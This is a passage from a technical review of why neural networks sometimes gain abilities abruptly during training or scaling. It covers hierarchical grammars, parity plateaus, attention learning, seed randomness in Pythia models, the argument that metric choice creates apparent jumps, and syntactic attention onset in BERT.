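In classification, all the levels become learnable together, but the order changes when a network has to produce new strings instead of labelling existing ones. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on strings from the Random Hierarchy Model. The noise replaces symbols at random, and the network learns to restore the originals.

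There are no labels in this task, so the network has to find synonyms from their context. Two pairs of symbols that often have the same neighbours probably come from the same symbol on the level above. Nearby symbols are closely related because only a few choices separate them, while distant symbols are connected only through higher levels. Each additional level weakens the relation and multiplies the data requirement by about $m$. To satisfy the rules at level $\ell$, counting from the bottom, the network needs a number of examples proportional to

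$$m^{\ell+1}.$$

If $m = 4$, each level needs about four times as much data as the one below. In classification, the label is at the top of the hierarchy, so the bottom sequences are the hardest to group, and the network has nothing easier to start with. In generation, the neighbouring symbols give it an easy start.

Favero and colleagues trained U-Nets, a type of convolutional network common in image generation, on datasets of different sizes. They stopped each run before the network began to memorise its examples, then had the network generate 1,024 strings and checked how many obeyed the rules at each level. With more data, the networks learned progressively higher levels, roughly as the formula predicts. In two-level grammars, the amount of data needed for half of the strings to obey the top-level rules grew in proportion to $m^3$. A simple clustering algorithm based on the same correlations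 needed nearly the same amount of data, which supports the proposed explanation.

The order also held over training time when the network received new strings at every step, so it does not depend on repeated data. In earlier work that Favero and colleagues build on, transformers that predict the last symbol of a string also learned the hierarchy in stages.

At intermediate stages, the generated strings are correct in short stretches but not as a whole. In the small grammar's notation, a network might produce only valid pairs but combine them into YY, which belongs to neither class. Favero and colleagues found a similar progression in diffusion models for web text and photographs. With more training, the models' output became coherent over longer distances.

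In his doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) changed everything that a hidden symbol had produced, kept the symbol itself the same, and tested how the network's internal activity responded. As the training set grew, the activity became insensitive to such changes at higher and higher levels, which suggests that the network had begun to represent the hidden symbols.

A deep grammar could therefore produce either one abrupt gain or a series of them, depending on the task. A series may not be visible in performance averaged over all levels. If the transition at each level takes a sixteenfold increase in data, as in the rough estimate for classification, and successive levels are only a factor of four apart, the transitions overlap. The average would then improve gradually, even though the network learns a definite set of rules.

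### A proof for deep networks

The formula $n_c m^L$ comes from comparing signal with noise, and experiments support it. This evidence doesn't guarantee that gradient descent can learn the whole hierarchy, because errors in the first layer could grow in the layers above. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can for a particular kind of network and training.

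Their network is convolutional and has one layer per level of the grammar. The layer closest to the input trains first, without the layers above it, and learns to predict the label from the first sequence in the string. Its output approximates the probability of each class given that sequence. Synonyms have the same class probabilities, so they get nearly the same output, which becomes the next layer's input. Between layers, a fixed random transformation moves different groups of synonyms far apart so that small errors do not accumulate.

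The total number of examples is of order

$$m^{(1+o(1))L},$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a correction that becomes negligible for long strings. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The network's designer knows $s$, so each filter can read exactly one group of symbols.
- Every level has the same number of symbols, every symbol has $m$ equally likely rules, and no sequence can come from two different symbols.
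- No valid sequence is too rare in the first position.
- Sequences that are not synonyms have sufficiently different class probabilities. At the bottom level, the difference must be at least on the order of $m^{-L/2}$.

Ren and colleagues show that randomly chosen rules very probably satisfy the last two conditions if the first symbol of each sequence is evenly distributed. This part of the proof covers grammars in which $m$, $s$ and the number of symbols grow slowly with the length of the string.

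The theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows, but it doesn't give a practical estimate for small grammars. Its bound includes the factor $v^2 m^2 s L$ as well as $m^L$. For the four-level example, the product of these two factors alone is about 8 million, while the heuristic formula gives 4,096 examples.

The proof also shows only that deep networks can learn efficiently, not that shallow networks must fail. And training one layer at a time makes the search for a solution unusually easy, because each stage is a ridge regression, a standard fitting problem with a single minimum that gradient descent reliably finds. In ordinary training, all layers change together and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best solution, so a network could have enough data to learn the rules and still take a long time to find them.

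## Hard-to-find circuits and chance: the training account

The sparse parity problems from the quanta experiments show most clearly how the training data can be enough to identify a solution long before the network finds it. Let $n$ be the number of input bits and $k$ the number that determine the parity. With 50 bits and three relevant ones, there are 19,600 possible triples. Each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so around 20 examples would be enough to identify the right triple. Gradient descent can't eliminate triples this way. If its training signal is slightly noisy, the number of steps it needs grows as a power of $n$, with an exponent proportional to $k$.

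The training account attributes abrupt gains to slow searches like this one, in which chance can affect whether and when a network finds a useful circuit.

### Why the loss stays flat

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained 15 network configurations on parity problems with up to 30 bits, of which two to four were relevant. All the configurations could solve the problems within 100,000 steps, though not in every run. Almost all showed a long plateau followed by a rapid drop in error.

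None of a million runs finished almost immediately, which suggests that the network doesn't just try solutions at random until one works. If it did, some lucky runs would have finished that quickly. When Barak and colleagues repeated a run with the same starting weights and different examples, it took about as long as before. The timing therefore depended mostly on the starting weights, which are chosen at random before training begins.

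The weights make progress during the plateau because the training signal already favours the relevant bits. Write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, so that the label $y$ is the product of the relevant bits. Take a single neuron whose weights all start at 1 and which outputs the sum of the bits if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. With a simple loss, the average push on weight $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}\Big(\sum_j x_j > 0\Big)\right].$$

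The product $y\,x_i$ reduces to $k-1$ bits if bit $i$ is relevant, because that bit appears twice and cancels, and has $k+1$ bits if it is irrelevant. Whether the sum is positive is a majority vote, which correlates more strongly with the shorter product. With five bits, two of them relevant, the push is $3/16$ on the relevant weights and $-1/16$ on the others. The difference shrinks as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so detecting it through the noise takes about $n^{k-1}$ examples.

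A second solvable network shows why this progress doesn't reduce the error. It divides the inputs into $k$ groups with one relevant bit each, and multiplies $k$ weighted sums, one per group. If all weights start at 1, the relevant weights $w$ follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{k-1},$$

while the others stay the same on average. For $k = 3$, the solution is $w = 1/(1-t)$. Suppose that each group has 10,000 bits. The 9,999 irrelevant ones drown out the relevant one until $w$ reaches about 35, at which point the error is still 49 percent. This happens at $t = 0.97$, and the network has solved the problem by $t = 1$. Barak and colleagues prove that the share of time spent near guessing approaches 100 percent as the groups get larger.

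Their proof for ordinary two-layer networks is narrower. It requires special starting weights and batches large enough for the relevant bits to stand out after a single step, but the experiments also worked with small batches.

Luck matters more when the dataset is fixed and small. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) point out that some neurons happen to start with weights that let them find the relevant bits from fewer examples. A wider network has more neurons, so it is more likely to contain one of these. In 50 runs for each combination of width and dataset size, they found that a wider network could make up for a smaller dataset. Barak and colleagues found that extra width soon stopped helping when fresh data was unlimited.

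### Learning where to look

In transformers, the attention pattern is often the hard part to learn. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a transformer to fill in missing entries of a matrix, and its attention patterns became interpretable when the loss suddenly dropped. This change could be a side effect of the drop, so Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention on the correct positions throughout training in their sum task. The share rose gradually from nearly 0 to nearly 0.8, and had already grown noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling.

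Gopalani and Hu also started new networks with parts from a trained one. With the trained attention weights and embeddings, the rest of the network learned the task without a significant plateau. With the trained feed-forward network or the trained embeddings alone, the plateau remained. The bottleneck was therefore learning which positions to attend to rather than doing the addition. They leave open why attention takes so long to learn.

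Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, offer an explanation. Their simplest network reads $T$ vectors of $d$ numbers each, and the right answer is a fixed linear function of the last one. The network has to learn both the function and which vector to use. Let $w$ measure how well it has learned the function, and $a$ how much higher its attention score for the last vector is than for the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they follow

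$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1+a}{T\sqrt d}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \frac{w}{T\sqrt d}.$$

Attending to the right vector doesn't help the network until it has learned something about the function. It learns the function slowly at first, because the relevant vector makes up only $1/T$ of what it processes until attention shifts to that vector. Progress on each speeds up the other, and the plateau lasts for a time roughly proportional to $T\sqrt d$. Simulations matched this closely. Ordinary two-layer transformers also took longer with longer inputs and more dimensions, but the exponents were different.

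If the relevant vector appears $B$ times in each input, the plateau becomes about $B$ times shorter. It also becomes shorter if the same vector is the relevant one in many training examples. This makes the data less varied, yet the network improved sooner even on test data without the repetition. If only the amount of distinct evidence mattered, the network should have improved later. But the advantage is temporary, and Zucchet and colleagues found that too much repetition can lead to overfitting.

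### Ten runs of the same language model

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same process in real language models. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Each run has 154 checkpoints over 143,000 training steps.

Baherwani and colleagues mainly use a repetition task, in which the model reads a string that ends in 9, then the same string without its last token, and has to predict the 9. They count the ability as present once the right token is the model's most likely prediction. To find when the ability emerged, they first checked the final model. If it was right, they repeatedly halved the range of checkpoints to find the first one that was also right, and took the midpoint between that checkpoint and the one before it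 as the point of emergence. This method assumes that a model never loses the ability once it has gained it, which they checked.

All ten runs learned the task at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some runs of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds among models of the same size. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints.

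Three other tasks gave similar results:

- Completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, which induction heads can do. Even small models learned this early.
- Continuing a numbered list.
- Working out that Mary is the recipient in a sentence that mentions Mary once and John twice. At around 124 million parameters, most runs lacked this ability.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint with the ability to the one just before it. They ran both on the same prompt and replaced one head's attention pattern in the earlier model with the pattern from the later model. Everything else in the earlier model stayed the same, including the information that the head passes on from each position. They then measured how much the probability of the right token rose.

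The researchers excluded heads whose attention had merely shifted towards the first token, then selected the 16 with the largest effect. Replacing the attention patterns of all 16 together recovered most of the later model's performance, but replacing fewer had a weaker effect. In the repetition task, two of the heads had learned to attend to the previous token and to the token to be copied.

This is causal evidence from a real language model that the earlier checkpoint could already use the right attention patterns but couldn't yet produce them. It doesn't show why the patterns were hard to learn. The inserted patterns also specify where the later model attends, and other parts of that model may have helped compute this.

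Two details make the jumps less clear-cut. Late checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so a gain that looks instantaneous could have taken that long. Each result also comes from a single prompt, because different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times. In seven runs of the largest model, the influential heads for different repetition prompts overlapped by 23 percent on average, compared with 5 percent for random heads. The model seems to have learned a partly shared mechanism, along with something that determines when to apply it.

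Chance also has less influence on broader measures. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), who trained the additional Pythia runs, found in *PolyPythias* that accuracy on standard benchmarks was generally consistent across seeds. The only exceptions were two runs at 410 million parameters, both with sudden spikes in the loss. However, on two question sets, agreement on individual answers between models of the same size was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Models with similar total scores can therefore have different sets of abilities. The runs differed in both starting weights and data order, so they can't show which of the two affects the timing.

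Some training events occur regardless of the random seed. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that all nine runs of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model went through a phase of below-chance accuracy on a task with a repeated name.

### Three cells out of sixteen

Nobody knows the correct attention pattern for a sentence, so Baherwani and colleagues also built tasks in which the pattern is known. In the linear-map task, a transformer reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 output bits. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits, and the choice of three stays fixed throughout training. The task thus consists of 16 sparse parity problems, each with 560 possible triples.

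A one-layer transformer with eight attention heads solved these problems one at a time, and each solution produced a sudden drop in the loss. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads changed from nearly uniform attention to the correct pattern for one output bit. The order and timing of the drops varied with the seed. When Baherwani and colleagues raised the attention scores at the correct positions, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

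The difficulty depended on both the input length and the number of relevant bits. With 8 input bits, the network could learn any version of the task. With 16, it struggled most when about half of the bits were relevant, which is also where the number of possible subsets is largest (12,870). With 32, it almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them. The number of subsets can't be the whole explanation, because there are 496 ways to choose 2 bits out of 32, fewer than the 560 ways to choose 3 out of 16.

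The second task separates the length of the input from the complexity of the rules. It uses cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on three neighbouring cells in the current row. Longer rows led to longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When attention scores were raised to help the network, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every length. Changing the number of rules, the number of colours or how many times a rule applied per step mostly did not affect the plateau. The plateau ended at the first small improvement, so these changes could still affect how long the network took to master the task.

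The length of a plateau depends on the architecture as well as the data. Adding attention heads helped on both tasks, but networks with 8 or 12 layers failed at the linear map that a single layer could learn. MLP-Mixer, which combines positions using learned weights that don't depend on the input, learned the linear map about ten times faster than the transformer but did worse on the cellular automata.

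### Two peaks across seeds

If chance decides whether a run succeeds, a series with one model per size can be misleading. Suppose a successful run scores 90 and a failed one scores 0, and the probability of success at five increasing sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. The average score rises steadily from 9 to 81. But someone who trains one model of each size has a 57 percent chance of seeing a single clean jump from 0 to 90. In most other cases, the score goes up and down.

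Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that many published jumps have this origin. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds per model size. At many sizes, the distribution of scores had two peaks, separating runs that could handle the longer numbers from those that couldn't. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. A counting task with 250 seeds also produced two peaks.

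Some size thresholds remain even though a run's success depends partly on chance. When Zhao and colleagues varied the depth of networks trained on the addition task, successful runs first appeared abruptly, at three layers. On the counting task, no single-layer network succeeded on longer sequences, whatever its width. These tasks seem to require a minimum capacity, but it can be well below the size at which most runs succeed.

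Repeating the full training for larger models would have taken too much compute. Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They trained the model with 500 million parameters using 80 seeds for each mix. When MMLU made up 5 percent of the data, most runs scored near zero. At 10 percent, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all runs scored around or above the guessing level. A model three times as large consistently reached the guessing level with the 10 percent mix.

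The gap between the groups mainly reflects whether a model had learned to give a valid answer, since even a model that only guesses falls in the upper group. The runs also shared almost all of their pretrained weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about the role of chance in training from scratch.

The last experiment concerns English questions. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a model has to move the main verb's "does" to the front. A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary, would wrongly move "doesn't". All the question examples in the training data fit both rules. Across 80 seeds, most six-layer models followed the correct rule on new sentences, but some followed the simpler one and scored zero. The three-layer models' scores formed a single cluster around 70 percent, because these models applied neither rule consistently.

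Strict scoring can't explain all of this. For addition, Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over the examples, and still found two peaks. A statistical test confirmed that the loss on MMLU and on the question task also had two peaks, but the ordinary training loss of the language models had a single smooth peak.

Chance plays a different role here than in the Pythia experiments. A small Pythia model that hasn't learned to repeat a string might still learn to with more training. But a network that has learned the wrong rule for questions already fits its training examples, so more training may not change the rule.

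### Where the accounts conflict

The training account conflicts most sharply with the quanta account, which predicts that skills appear in order of how often they are used and that chance has little effect on when they appear. But the Pythia models learned the same skill at very different times, and some never learned it. In the linear-map task, all 16 parity problems are equally complex and appear in every example. The network solved them one at a time, although it would have solved them together if timing depended only on frequency.

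Baherwani and colleagues nevertheless see their results as support for the quanta account, since the network learned discrete skills abruptly. The results are consistent with that account if a skill's frequency determines roughly when it appears and the search for its circuit adds a random delay. Skills could then still appear in a similar order across models, as long as their frequencies differ enough to outweigh the random delays.

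A slow search for the right attention pattern could supply a mechanism missing from the percolation account and explain why the transition in Lubana and colleagues' artificial language came so late. It wouldn't by itself explain why the transition point scales with the square root of the number of properties. A direct test would be to raise the attention scores at the right positions, as in the sum task, and see whether the transition moves to the point where the graph becomes connected.

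In the Random Hierarchy Model, the bottleneck is instead a shortage of examples. Better attention can't make up for evidence missing from the data, so the training account applies only once there is enough data.

A difficult search also doesn't explain why one circuit improves many predictions at once. Solving one row of the linear map produces an equally abrupt gain but doesn't help with the other 15. Induction heads help with so much text because passages of all kinds repeat names and phrases. Without that repetition, a network could learn the same circuit just as suddenly with almost no improvement in its predictions.

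## Jumps produced by the scoring rule

The training account attributes an abrupt gain to a change inside the network. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue instead that models may improve smoothly and predictably as they grow, while the rule for scoring their answers turns this improvement into a jump in the score.

### How smooth progress becomes a sharp curve

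Their main example is the addition of whole numbers. Suppose that the average loss on each token of the answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The model then gets a single token right with probability $p = e^{-\ell(N)}$. Exact match gives credit only if the whole answer is right, so if errors are independent, the product formula gives the model a score of $p^n$ on answers with $n$ tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues compare exact match with token edit distance, the number of token changes, additions or deletions needed to correct the answer. This distance is roughly $n(1-p)$.

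For example, suppose that the answer has five tokens and that ten times the parameters halve the loss:

| Relative size | Loss per token | One token right | All five right | Wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14% | 0.005% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 0.6 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first row, but exact match stays close to zero for the first two models and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the second would score zero about half the time. If researchers also test only a few large models, the rise looks even more sudden.

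The formula has a consequence that weakens the argument. Since

$$p^n = \exp\left(-n\left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{\alpha}\right) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{c\,n^{1/\alpha}}{N}\right)^{\alpha}\right),$$

a longer answer has the same effect as a larger constant $c$. On a logarithmic axis, the curve for five tokens has exactly the same shape as the curve for one token. It just lies further to the right, at models about 200 times larger in this example. Exact match brings the flat start of the curve into view but doesn't make the rise steeper.

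The steepness depends only on $\alpha$, not on the length of the answer. For the score to climb from 10 to 80 percent between 13 and 175 billion parameters, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.9, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076 for the average loss on text. A jump that steep would therefore require the loss on arithmetic answers to fall much faster than the average loss, which the scoring rule can't explain.

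Multiple-choice grading works differently. A model that gives the right one of two options a probability of 49 percent gets no credit, while one that gives it 51 percent gets full credit. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes such a score as

$$A_s = \mathbb{P}\{Z_s > \tau\},$$

where $Z_s$ is a continuous measure of performance at scale $s$ and $\tau$ is the threshold for credit. On a single question, a tiny improvement can move the score from 0 to 1. The average over a whole test jumps only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same scale. If their difficulties vary widely, the average rises gradually despite the strict grading.

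### GPT-3, BIG-Bench and vision networks

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models then available to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump as model size increased. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved smoothly.

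They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as $p^n$ predicts. This is good evidence that strict scoring and small tests hid real progress in the smaller models. It is weaker evidence that the progress was smooth, because there were only four models and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so a sudden change could have occurred somewhere in that gap.

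For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-Bench. Their emergence score divides the difference between a family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. A high score means most of the improvement came in a few large steps. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence by this measure. In a separate, hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, over 92 percent appeared under either multiple-choice grading or exact match.

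That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses these two rules, since common metrics will naturally account for many of the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some jumps could be due to chance. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, there are some 88,000 combinations in which to find one. (The paper gives about a million, which doesn't match its own figures.)

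LaMDA's outputs were available, so they could also be rescored with a different metric. On tasks where LaMDA showed a jump under multiple-choice grading, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options.

Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in image networks:

- Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs had an average error that fell smoothly with size. Counting only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, such as 0.003, produced a sudden gain.
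- Transformers that classify handwritten characters improved gradually on single images but abruptly when they had to get several in a row right.
- A convolutional network for handwritten digits showed the same contrast.

These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring created the jumps in language models. The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it states that others may be real. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

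### Partial credit for addition

In their 2024 preprint, Lubana and colleagues object that edit distance ignores the structure of addition. If the right answer is 21, then 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit and get the same score, although 22 is much closer. (They state that this score is 1, but their printed formula averages the errors in the two digits and gives 0.5 for both answers.) They argue that someone who ignores the structure of a task can always find a continuous measure, but that this measure may not track progress towards learning the task.

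The example shows that edit distance is a poor measure of numerical error, but numerical error is also a poor measure of whether a model is learning to add. A model that adds each column of 478 + 356 correctly but doesn't carry gets 724, which is off by 110. A model that can't add and only estimates might answer 830, which is off by 4.

A better version of the objection is that averaging over digits can hide abrupt jumps. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, while the others may require carrying. If models learned each digit abruptly but at a different model size, the average edit distance could still fall fairly smoothly. A smooth fall therefore doesn't prove that the probability of getting each digit right rises smoothly. It still shows that models can improve while their exact-match score stays at zero, and Lubana and colleagues' example doesn't refute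 that.

### A threshold in the training loss

The most direct reply uses continuous measures on real language models. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested each model on 12 datasets about every 43 billion tokens during training and plotted the results against training loss instead of model size. Results from all three models fell on the same curve, so a small model did about as well as a large one with the same loss.

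Performance improved from the start on eight datasets, but on the other four it stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then climbed. These four are MMLU, C-Eval (similar exam questions in Chinese), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, where lower is better. The probability also stayed at chance level until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this isn't progress on the task. On questions with four options, a model that always puts full confidence in option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so only a score below 0.75 is evidence of ability.

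The same objection may apply to the LaMDA result. Du and colleagues suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier scores in their figures by the number of options. If so, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks shown, and only the largest model would beat it. The smooth improvement of the smaller models would then mostly reflect less confident guessing. This depends on Du and colleagues being right about the calculation, but even if they are wrong, a continuous measure can make progress look gradual by mixing the ability in question with something easier to learn.

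They make a similar point about the loss on correct answers, which Mengzhou Xia and colleagues found improved smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. A model can make both the right and the wrong options more probable, for instance by learning what kind of answer to expect. In Xia and colleagues' results, the probabilities of right and wrong options began to diverge only at the end of training.

For MMLU and C-Eval, this reply counts against the claim that strict grading alone creates the flat stretch. Scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, which is evidence against another explanation, that models stay at chance until they learn to answer with a letter. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU and C-Eval scores stay flat for longer because the questions are harder.

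The reply doesn't establish a sudden jump, however. Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs" below the threshold, so their curves show a bend. The bend would look gentler on a plot against model size, because each successive reduction in the loss takes a larger increase in parameters. They also didn't use a continuous measure for the mathematical problems, so exact-match scoring could still explain the flat stretch there. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenizer, so other developers can't use it as a general warning level.

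### Score, probability and mechanism

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one:

1. The score on a test jumps.
2. The probability that the model gives to the right answer jumps.
3. The mechanism inside the network that produces the answer changes abruptly.

The scoring argument explains why the first claim is true. The jump under exact match is also real for anyone who needs a completely correct answer, because a sum with one wrong digit is useless on an invoice. But the argument shows that the other two claims do not follow from the first. In Okawa and colleagues' image models, for example, the score for all attributes together rose suddenly while the score with partial credit rose smoothly.

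To refute the second claim for a particular task, a researcher has to measure the probabilities. Edit distance on GPT-3's outputs is only indirect evidence. In some cases, the claim is supported by measurements that a scoring threshold could not have produced. Baherwani and colleagues found that the probability of the right token in Pythia models jumped between consecutive checkpoints, and Olsson and colleagues measured the gain from induction heads directly in the loss.

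The probability a model assigns to the correct answer can also jump, for instance from one in a million to one in a hundred, without changing the score if the model's top answer is still wrong.

The third claim requires evidence from inside the network, because the probability curve alone can't prove or refute it. A circuit could form abruptly but at first have little influence on the answer, so the curve would stay smooth. A sudden rise in probability can also follow gradual internal changes. In Gopalani and Hu's sum task, attention shifted gradually to the right positions before the loss visibly dropped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) cites a similar delay in language models, where circuits for recalling facts form before the models' outputs reflect those facts.

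The local learning coefficient is a measure of internal change that doesn't depend on test scores. It describes how quickly the set of nearby weights with almost the same loss shrinks as the permitted difference in loss gets smaller. In transformers, its trend changes at the same points in training as known events such as the formation of particular circuits. But Barez and colleagues note that researchers have mostly made these matches after training was over. Nobody has yet shown that the coefficient can predict a transition in advance.

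### Later tests

Work since 2024 has found both hidden progress and thresholds that continuous measures don't remove. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that small models improve consistently on tasks where ordinary tests show only minor gains, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues' point about small test sets. But Zhao and colleagues' two groups of training runs remained separate under a continuous loss.

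The broadest test covers models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. The researchers accounted for differences between architectures and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks.

This result counts against the view that abrupt gains are common on such benchmarks, but it doesn't particularly favour the scoring account. MMLU gives no credit for a nearly right choice, and GSM8K normally gives none for a nearly right number, yet neither showed a jump. Du and colleagues, however, found a threshold on both datasets. The findings are compatible if model families reach the critical loss at different sizes, because pooling thousands of models would then blur the individual thresholds.

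Averaging over questions can hide changes too. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions first fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, fell and then rose again. These opposite trends initially cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply once performance on the easy questions began to improve again. A flat score can therefore come from the mix of questions as well as from strict grading, and a continuous measure wouldn't necessarily reveal the opposite trends.

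*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, at the same point in training. These breaks are therefore unlikely to be artefacts of the scoring rule. But the measures describe overlapping properties of the model's language, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent measures.

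Recent overviews still disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the case that smooth measures remove the jumps, while *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that the jumps remain under such measures and are a real feature of learning. Each view is correct for some tasks. Settling the question for the largest models would require the outputs, and preferably the probabilities, of several models from the same family. Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't get these for PaLM or Chinchilla in 2023, and most later tests have used models that researchers could download or train themselves.

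## Does learning syntax bring later language abilities?

If the percolation account and the Random Hierarchy Model are right, learning a structure must cause the later abilities, not just coincide with them. In Lubana and colleagues' artificial language, attention first looked sparse at around 1,000 iterations, when the network had learned to write grammatical sentences. But the recordings were 1,000 iterations apart, so we can't tell from them which came first.

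A better test is to change the structure and see whether the abilities change. Baherwani and colleagues did this by transplanting attention patterns between checkpoints, but that doesn't show which patterns a model needs in order to learn. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues intervened during training instead in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), using a structure that linguists could already describe.

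### Attention that follows the parse tree

The model was BERT, a transformer that Google introduced in 2018. BERT is a masked language model. It reads a text with 15 percent of the tokens hidden and predicts the hidden tokens from the words on both sides, rather than predicting the next token.

A dependency parse links each word in a sentence to the word it modifies, called its parent. In "The bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests" is "builds". In a trained BERT, some attention heads each specialise in one kind of link, such as the one between an adjective and its noun. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

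They measure it by treating each head as a crude parser. The head's guess for the parent of a word is the other word to which it has the strongest attention link, in either direction. For each type of relation $R$, they pick the head that guesses right most often and call its guess $\hat f_R$. The unlabeled attachment score is the share of all links that these best heads find:

$$\text{UAS} = \frac{1}{\sum_R |R|}\sum_R\sum_{(x_i,x_j)\in R}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat f_R(x_i)=x_j\big],$$

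where $x_j$ is the parent of $x_i$. They calculated it on 1,000 *Wall Street Journal* documents with known parse trees. The score doesn't measure syntax alone. A head that always attends to the next word would find the parent of "ugly" in the example, simply because the two words are neighbours.

BLiMP, the test used to measure grammatical ability, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence, such as "These patients do respect themselves", and an ungrammatical one, such as "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score, so guessing is right 50 percent of the time.

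### Two jumps in BERT

Chen and colleagues trained BERT on Wikipedia and books with three seeds. Each step used 256 sequences of 512 tokens. The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, or 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. (The paper equates 100,000 steps with 13 million tokens, but its own settings give 13 billion.)

Two events took place during this fall. The attachment score shot up first, which they call the structure onset. It then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and the accuracy on BLiMP began to climb, which they call the capabilities onset. They date each onset to the step $t$ at which the curve $f$ bends upwards most sharply, meaning that

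$$\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

is largest for some fixed interval $\Delta$. Every curve has such a point, however gentle it is, so the evidence for an abrupt change comes from the curves themselves.

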